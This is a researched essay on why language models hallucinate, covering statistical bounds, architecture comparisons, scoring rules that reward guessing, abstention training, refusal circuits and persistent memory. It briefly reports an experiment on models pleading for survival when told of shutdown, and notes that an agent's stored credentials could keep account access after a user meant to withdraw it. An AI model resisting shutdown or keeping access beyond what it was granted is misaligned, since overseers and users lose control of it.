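Now suppose the model rejects some valid texts because it gives them too little probability. If these texts make up 20% of the training distribution, they make up 10% of the test. About 20% of a calibrated model's own output also consists of texts with such low probabilities. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid texts and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% is therefore errors, again about twice the 10% that the model mislabelled.

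### A thousand birthdays

Kalai and colleagues use this to predict how often a model will hallucinate about arbitrary facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The "singleton rate" is 200/1,000, or 20%, and a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays in the training text concern people who appear only once, then roughly 200 of the next 1,000 will concern people who haven't appeared at all. The model has learned that such sentences end in a date, so it guesses one, and is right about one time in 365. That gives about 199 false birthdays per 1,000 questions. The number of people mentioned once indicates how many people the training text left out, but those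 mentioned once need not cause any errors themselves, because a model can memorise a single mention.

The full theorem includes some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the corrections shrink to about two percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is 18% for a model with δ = 0.

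The singleton rate counts statements, not people. Suppose the training text covers 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each. That makes 8,200 statements, so the singleton rate is 2.4% rather than 20%. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they illustrate the theorem with 20% of "birthday facts". The theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If users ask more about obscure people, the error rate will probably be higher.

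Capital cities appear repeatedly in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier result, which covered neither prompts nor abstention. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of their bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with a further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements.

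### Calibration, and the way out

A weather forecaster's predictions are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The δ in these theorems measures calibration in a much weaker sense. For the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the set and the set's share of the training distribution.

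Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave these texts too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, and optimisation would make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor, so δ is zero where the penalty is at a minimum.

A model that gives the correct date for everyone in its training text and answers "I don't know" about everyone else never states a false birthday. In the example with a singleton rate of 20%, all of this model's output is above the threshold, but only about 80% of the training distribution is, because the text gives actual dates for the remaining people. So δ is about 0.2, and the lower bound drops to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

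This is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". To stop hallucinating, a model has to depart from the distribution of its training text by abstaining more often than that text does. They are not recommending overconfidence, since a model that abstains could still be perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense, giving each answer a percentage that matches how often such answers are correct.

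Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, probably because people write it when they lack the answer themselves. The author of an obituary knows the dates, so the obituary contains no example of abstaining, even though the model has no basis for giving the dates in obituaries outside its training text. Imitating such text doesn't teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer itself.

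The lower bound therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Kalai and Vempala warn that their version does not mean hallucination is inevitable, and they point to post-training as a remedy. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The measurements fit their account but come from a multiple-choice exam, so they concern a different kind of calibration.

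### Where the wiring does matter

One theorem in the *Nature* paper concerns architecture in the strict sense. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Such a model gives "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both prompts end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common, and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible answers, half of the model's answers are wrong whatever its parameters are.

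The general formula for questions with one correct answer and no option to abstain is

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt,

where C is the smallest number of choices for any question, and opt is the lowest mislabelling rate that any setting of the parameters can reach. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, which gives 1/2. Modern models have a milder version of the problem when they count letters, because they receive text as tokens and not as letters.

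Kalai and colleagues suspect that poor models also explain fabricated references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text. The theorem about singletons therefore gives no reason to expect invented ones. Kalai and Vempala made this argument in 2023 and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references, which fits this explanation well. If the statistics of rare facts were the cause, invented references should have been much harder to reduce.

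### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for an obstacle in the way a model combines what its parts know. The paper treats those parts, such as attention heads, as bidders in an auction. Each has private knowledge and tries to influence the answer, and an accounting rule charges or credits it for its influence. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

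- Truthfulness: each part does best by reporting what it knows.
- Information conservation: the charges and credits add up to zero. This is a formal stand-in for the idea that the model should not create knowledge from nothing.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the model gives the best answer that the reported knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no mechanism can have all four properties when the parts contest a fact, which roughly means that every part holds it. The case of two parts shows why. Let the value of an answer be the number of distinct facts in it. The interaction between the parts is the value when both reveal what they hold, minus the values when each reveals alone, plus the value when neither does. If both parts hold the same fact, the value is 0 when neither reveals it and 1 when either or both do, so the interaction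 is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If they hold different facts, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

A theorem from economics, by Green and Laffont, determines the payments that keep bidders truthful, except for an added amount for each bidder that can depend only on the other bidders' reports. With two bidders, these amounts add up to a function of one report plus a function of the other, and the interaction of such a sum is always zero. The added amounts therefore cannot offset an interaction of −1, so the budget does not balance.

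The result has little bearing on falsehood, as Karpowicz largely acknowledges. It establishes an imbalance in the account, which the paper interprets as excess confidence, and a true answer can be excessively confident too. The theorem does not cover every model or question. It no longer applies if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, or if some available answer expresses all the relevant truth. A related theorem about transformers implies an imbalance in every case, but its size depends on where one draws the boundaries between the parts, even when the model's output stays the same. No experiment in the paper tests whether attention heads behave like these bidders.

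Karpowicz's own example suggests that the trade-off is only a minor constraint on a model. A user asks how diplomatic talks ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It can report both facts and add that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because the user may find the answer unsatisfying. But the answer contains no fabrication, and a system's designers could prefer it.

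### Is the transformer to blame?

Among these proofs, only Karpowicz's theorem about transformers depends on the transformer's design. Kalai and Vempala write that their bound has "nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture", and their proof uses only the probabilities that a model gives to texts. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov instead attribute hallucination to the architecture. They argue that a transformer cannot decline to continue a text, and that attention relates words only to other words. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that time, mood and practical concerns anchor human understanding and rule out certain continuations from the start, such as a story in which Aristotle learns from Galileo.

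The claim about declining is mistaken, because "I don't know" is also a continuation that a model can learn to produce. GPT-5-mini did so on 63% of the questions in one of Kalai and colleagues' tests. Ackermann and Emanuilov also blame the training objective and the habit of rewarding complete answers, but these are part of training, not architecture.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence consists of seven completions by GPT-4 and an experiment that measured how often twelve models responded to prompts about being shut down with pleas for survival. All twelve are transformers, so the experiment cannot show what another architecture would do. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make the Galileo mistake, but they attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning and retrieval, and the remaining failures to the architecture. Their theory is hard to test if successes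 never count against it.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a minimum rate of hallucination, and a particular architecture could add to it, so the theorem does not rule out the transformer as a cause either. Kalai and Vempala expect that other architectures might make fewer mistakes about facts that appear repeatedly or follow rules. Researchers have to compare architectures directly to find out.

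*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024) compared many open models on 20 hallucination tasks. Some models used attention, some used the running summary of recurrent and state-space designs, and some used both. Factual accuracy depended on model size. Recurrent and mixed models were often more faithful at small sizes, but they improved less with size and instruction training.

Sadi and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by comparing five pairs of models, each made up of a Pythia transformer and a Mamba state-space model. Both families learned from the same collection of text with the same tokens, and the models in each pair are similar in size. On 200 difficult factual questions, the largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each got three right, and both gave false answers to 182. Replacing attention made no visible difference, but the test could hardly have detected one with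 both scores so close to zero.

The architectures did differ on a second test. Sadi and colleagues hid a false statement, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones, and then asked the models about that point. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood when the text was 31 lines long.

| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
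| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

The gap remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models had learned. An inability to retrieve information from the text also doesn't explain the results for the two largest Mamba-type models, which usually found a planted true statement when they had no other source for the answer. Sadi and colleagues left out the smallest pair because those models often failed to retrieve the planted statement.

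It is less clear that this is a difference in hallucination, because the prompts included worked examples instructing the model to answer only from the text. A model that repeated the planted falsehood was following those instructions, and one that gave the true capital was departing from the document. The experiment shows that attention copies more reliably from the context window, which helps when the document is right and hurts when it is wrong. Mamba's results also rise and fall as model size increases, which suggests that something besides the architecture affects them. Sadi and colleagues note that the models in each pair differ in training settings and other parts of their design.

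Sadi and colleagues tested another common explanation, that models write from left to right and cannot recover from their first mistake. They took 111 wrong answers from three instruction-trained models, replaced the first false fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different false fact reduced it about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only two of the 111 right, so on these questions they mostly lacked the correct fact, rather than having it and committing too early to a wrong answer.

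Diffusion language models start with a blank answer and fill in its words over many passes instead of writing from left to right, and every position can draw on every other. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two of them with conventional models. LLaDA-8B is paired with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar architecture and size, and Dream-7B is paired with Qwen2.5-7B, whose parameters were the starting point for Dream's training. Of the short factual questions that the models answered, LLaDA got 95% wrong and LLaMA 86%, while Dream got 93% wrong and Qwen 89%. The diffusion models were also more likely to accept questions about things that don't exist.

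So changing the order of writing slightly increased fabrication in these models. Guo and Tan suggest this is partly due to immature design, because the models they tested cannot revise a word once they have filled it in. They also acknowledge that the pairs are not perfectly matched, since even a light conversion to diffusion changes a model's parameters and may change what it knows.

These experiments leave out the most important comparison, between two models that differ only in architecture, are large enough to answer many of the questions correctly, and have had the same pretraining and the same post-training to abstain when unsure. Without it, nobody can say how much the transformer adds to the minimum fabrication rate set by the statistics of rare facts, or whether another architecture would be easier to train to say "I don't know".

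## Fabrication: what training and scoring change

The lower bounds on hallucination apply to a model that has only been pretrained, and post-training could teach that model to say "I don't know". Yet models still invent answers after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade them. On nearly all influential tests, saying "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

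### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is tested on a birthday it has not learned, and gets one point for the right answer and nothing otherwise. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than one that declines to answer when it doesn't know. The same is true for any question where a guess might be right.

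Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Some exams for people deduct points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

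q − L(1 − q),

which is above zero exactly when

q > L/(1 + L).

With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. With L = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. By answering, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average when L is 3, but loses 1 point on average when L is 9. For the unknown birthday, abstaining is better if the penalty is above 1/364 of a point.

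No single value of L suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when unsure elsewhere.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results when the prompt said that only right answers count and asked for a best guess.

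| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts right answers to the plain questions, although it was wrong nearly four times as often as the other model. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show why one abstains more.

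The two GPT-5-mini rows are better evidence about causes because both use the same parameters. Adding one instruction raised the share of wrong answers from a fifth to three quarters. Accuracy rose by less than six points, so the model was right on only about one in ten of the questions it had previously left blank.

### Asking the model twice

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from using a fix that works. They again used SimpleQA, this time with four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't.

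| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The error figures come from subtracting each model's published score at L = 1 from its accuracy, so rounding may put them off by a point.)

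The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy table would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the check improved every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated their penalty, scores were higher with the check at every penalty tested, including zero, where the system chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

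Stating the penalty also helped models without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The prompt gave them the rule, so they either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on a sound estimate, and the experiment does not show which.

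It also does not show that accuracy tests caused these models to hallucinate, since nobody changed how the models were trained. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with accuracy scores in mind. This is plausible because the companies publish the scores with each release, but the paper does not measure how strongly the scores influence those choices. Testing for a causal effect requires training the same model under different rewards.

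### Training the same model under two rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small open models. The first reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second was the same, except that abstaining scored 0.

The training has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one falsehood and one "I don't know". Under the first reward, both score −1, so the training favors neither. Under the second, "I don't know" scores above the average and becomes more likely.

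The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with no documents supplied.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, abstaining scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
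| Qwen, abstaining scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This strongly supports the incentive argument. Changing one number in the reward cut Llama's errors by two thirds and Qwen's by four fifths, without changing either model's architecture or pretraining. The reward that ignored abstention made both models hallucinate more than they had before the training.

Under the second reward, the models also gave fewer right answers than under the first, with accuracy about 6 points lower for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, using Llama on a question set called CRAG with retrieved documents. If abstaining scores a, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0, which moves that threshold from 25% to 50%, reduced errors from 26.9% to 19.4% and right answers by only about one point. Raising a again to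 0.5, for a threshold of 75%, was a worse trade-off, removing another 3.6 points of errors but about 6 points of right answers.

Cruder training can reduce accuracy far more. R-Tuning, an older method, finds questions the model cannot answer and trains it to reply "I don't know". The resulting Llama model abstained on 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, when it had answered 83% of them correctly before R-Tuning. The model trained with Wei and colleagues' second reward answered 85% correctly, although that training had not included mathematics.

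### Stated confidence and stated targets

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward for an answer with stated confidence c:

reward = k − (c − k)²,

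where k is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.40 points if it claims certainty and 0.49 if it says 70%. In general the best c is the true probability q, and the expected reward is then q². The model therefore gains by being honest about its confidence, and also by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In the MIT experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high. But a model trained with RLCR still gives false answers, only with low stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model that was always wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 0% confidence. Someone therefore has to check the stated confidence, or software outside the model has to withhold answers below a cut-off.

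*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to apply the cut-off itself. Each prompt states a target p, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least p. The penalty for an error is p/(1 − p), which is the threshold formula solved for L.

An earlier team had tried this reward, but their model behaved the same at every target. He and colleagues trace the failure to a step that divides the rewards within each group of answers by their spread. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer scores −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives wrong answers −1 and abstentions +1 at both targets. He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets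 as training went on, because the large penalties there made it unstable.

Averaged over eight tests, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. Its knowledge seems intact, since it got 46.6% right when the prompt required an answer to every question, against 47.1% for the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

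The trained model scored lowest on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts. This model can supply about 5% of them, and the statistics of pretraining predict the most hallucination on such rare facts. He and colleagues scored a right answer as 1 − p, an error as −p and an abstention as 0. The model averaged −0.107, about half the loss under ordinary training (−0.213), but it would have scored 0 by abstaining on every question. The training questions came from mathematics and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, so the habit of abstaining may not have carried over fully.

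### What researchers found inside the models

If a model can learn to abstain, something in its network must distinguish questions it can answer from questions it cannot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that the model declined unfamiliar questions by default. Circuits that respond to known names switched the refusal off, sometimes wrongly. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan switches it off, and the model can answer. A name like that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to switch it off even though the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then makes something up.

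In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals and shown that they affect behaviour. Artificially strengthening the signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the signals in the base model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version, so they infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. On this account, a model learns to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and post-training connects that distinction to saying "I don't know".

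Not all models refuse by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, answers by default and refuses only as an exception. All 147 refusals concerned events after the end of the model's training data. None of the 32,768 internal features marked an answer as invented. The paper suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. That fits the reward experiments, though the models in these studies also differ in size and pretraining.

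Other researchers have looked for the source of hallucination in individual neurons, the smallest units of the feed-forward networks. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer will be a hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters. In one of them, nine of 348,160 neurons were enough to identify which of two answers was hallucinated and which was correct 81% of the time on trivia questions. With other small sets of neurons, the figure was 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions from web searches. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, which probably made detection easier.

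Hallucinations turned out to be much easier to predict than to control. Silencing the nine neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect is statistically significant but small. If the grading counted refusals as wrong, as it did when the neurons were selected, some of the drop may come from the model refusing more often. The neurons were also not special, since 19 of the 22 that the method selected across three question sets had activity closely matching that of neurons it had passed over. So the network contains usable warning signs of a hallucination, but no small part that developers could remove to stop it.

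### Facts that a model has and does not use

The errors discussed so far occur when a model lacks a fact and answers anyway. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have the fact and still answer wrongly.

Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi except for the detail that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model must choose a name without using the web. Two separate questions check whether it has the facts needed to decide.

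With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. GPT-5.2 with extensive reasoning chose wrong 10.3% of the time, and had answered both separate questions correctly in 53% of those errors. Across all the models and settings, the model had answered both separate questions incorrectly in at most 5.5% of errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

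A second part of TrapQA puts the decisive information in the question itself. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between walking and driving to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 such everyday choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in the pretraining text and outweigh the rarer condition in the prompt. Their theorem supporting this explanation assumes that the prompt does not change the model's relative preference between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. They also acknowledge that they could not measure the frequencies in closed models' training data. The simplest version of the explanation, that models prefer famous names, is inconsistent with their own data, because every model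 made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

This does not refute the incentive argument, because the model had to choose an answer to every question and got no credit for abstaining. Hu and colleagues exclude failures of abstention from their conclusions. But the finding does limit what better scoring can achieve. A penalty for errors makes a model hold back when it is unsure, and the model makes many of these errors confidently. Hu and colleagues used the scientist questions to test three detectors based on the uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B. Given one right and one wrong answer, the detectors picked out the wrong one only 53 to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking the model twice would probably miss many such errors too, because it tends to repeat the same mistake.

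Changing how the models were run helped more. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors. Allowing more reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but made Gemini slightly worse.

### How often current models make things up

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

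The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, not how many of all its answers are wrong.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12/21), which means that despite having the highest net score, it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get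 right.

A low hallucination rate by itself is weak evidence that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In mid-2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

The best results have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's page was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. Version 1.1 made the test harder by dropping questions that most models could already answer, so the gains since then are not due to an easier test. Memorisation does not seem to explain them either, because net scores on the published and the secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

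For someone reading a single answer, the most useful figure is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got 12 out of 91 wrong, or about 13%, excluding partial answers, on questions chosen to be difficult.

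## Persistent memory: what a model retains and what is stored for it

If a user corrects one of those wrong answers, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. The second complaint Bertina and Shakeri discuss is that a language model keeps nothing between sessions. Yet some chat products bring up details from earlier conversations, so what the model retains has to be distinguished from what the product stores for it.

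### What counts as persistent state

Persistent state is information from earlier use that survives the session and changes later behaviour. One example is a saved note such as "the user is vegetarian", which a product places before next week's question. The note is part of the product's state, because the model's parameters have not changed. A model's knowledge of capital cities is not persistent state, because it comes from training. The text in the context window is not either, because it is gone when the session ends. Cached keys and values can outlast a session, but they do not count because they only save computation.

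In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also count unfinished tasks, permissions and login credentials as persistent state. A stored credential would not usually be called a memory, but an agent may still be able to use it to get into an account long after the user meant to withdraw access.

Suppose half of a product's users have a dog called Rex and the other half have one called Bella. Each user opens a new session and asks, "What is my dog called?" The model receives the same text from everyone, so it gives everyone the same probabilities and is right at best half the time. No setting of the parameters θ changes this as long as all users share one θ and the context window contains nothing from earlier sessions. The operator decides both conditions. The same network could answer correctly if the operator trained a separate copy for each user,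 or if the product put the dog's name before the question. The failure therefore comes from how the operator runs the model and is not architectural in the strict sense.

### Why developers keep the parameters fixed

Developers have several reasons not to let a deployed model learn from its users. The best known is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys abilities the network already had. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to shared parameters, meaning that the same numbers contribute to many unrelated answers. Pretraining mixes all kinds of text, so if a change helps with one kind but harms another, the error on the second kind soon rises and training reverses the change. Training on one new fact lacks this correction because it includes no other text.

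In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After all the training, they tested the model on the first 19 facts. When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model, without this training but with the relevant fact in its prompt, answered 91% correctly, though under more lenient grading.

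A further experiment separately changed how varied the training examples were for an old fact and for the ten facts taught after it. The model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the old fact when the later training was repetitive, and 44 to 48% when it was varied. Whether the old fact's own examples were repetitive or varied made no clear difference. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact usually remained more probable than before training. In the runs with repetitive training, a median of 69% of the original increase in probability remained. Much of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still in its parameters, but the model could no longer use it to answer the questions.

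So even with the same architecture, forgetting depends heavily on the training data. Developers can reduce it further by mixing old material into the new training, a method called rehearsal or replay. Lin and colleagues object that the amount of material to rehearse grows as the model learns more. Larger language models may also forget more, according to evidence cited in *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that learns from feedback during deployment.

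Another reason for keeping the parameters fixed is the computing and storage that updating them for each user would require. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one training step on all parameters over a long text takes as much computing as generating about 1.2 times as many tokens as the text contains, or about 120,000 tokens for a 100,000-token conversation. Each step also makes the cached keys and values useless, because they were computed with the old parameters. At one byte per parameter, each user's copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take 552 gigabytes.

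If users share one set of parameters instead, what one person teaches the model may appear in another person's answers. Removing it is hard because no single parameter holds it. An operator could give each user an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. This would keep users' data apart and cost less than a full copy of the model for each user.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider the loss of certification a more serious problem with retraining than the computing it requires. A released model accumulates test reports, security reviews and approvals that all refer to one exact file. If the operator trains the model on a changed policy, this produces a different file, and the reviewers have to start again.

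Of these reasons, only forgetting is closely tied to the model's architecture. Cost depends mostly on how many parameters change, and the privacy risk comes from sharing those parameters between users. Safety testing would be a problem for any system that keeps learning, because a test cannot cover what the system learns afterwards.

### Models that change while they read

Some researchers have changed the model so that part of it keeps learning during use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine a small memory network, M, with attention that covers only a limited stretch of text. M learns to produce a token's value from its key, and its parameters change as the model reads. For each new token, the software computes the gradient of M's error, which shows how M's parameters would have to change to reduce that error. A large gradient means that the token differs from what M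 has stored, and the paper uses it as a measure of surprise. The basic update is

M(t) = M(t−1) + S(t), where S(t) = η S(t−1) − λ ∇ℓ(M(t−1); x(t)).

Here x(t) is the new token, ∇ℓ is the gradient and λ is the step size. The term η S(t−1) carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, so M also stores what follows a surprising passage. A decay mechanism gradually weakens old content to make room.

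Behrouz and colleagues tested this by hiding one item in 16,000 tokens of text. In the hardest version, the best Titans model found the item 95.2% of the time. Three rival models that compress their input into a fixed-size memory scored 0. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

The Titans paper came without public code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model in *Titans Revisited*. The memory module improved on attention alone, but the whole model did not always beat established ones. The researchers also froze everything except the memory and let it learn from new text. Performance hardly changed over 50 passes through the data and then slowly got worse, possibly because the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The rebuilt model was small and processed short texts, so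 it is weak evidence about a large Titans model, but it shows that adding a part that can change is not enough to make a model learn while in use.

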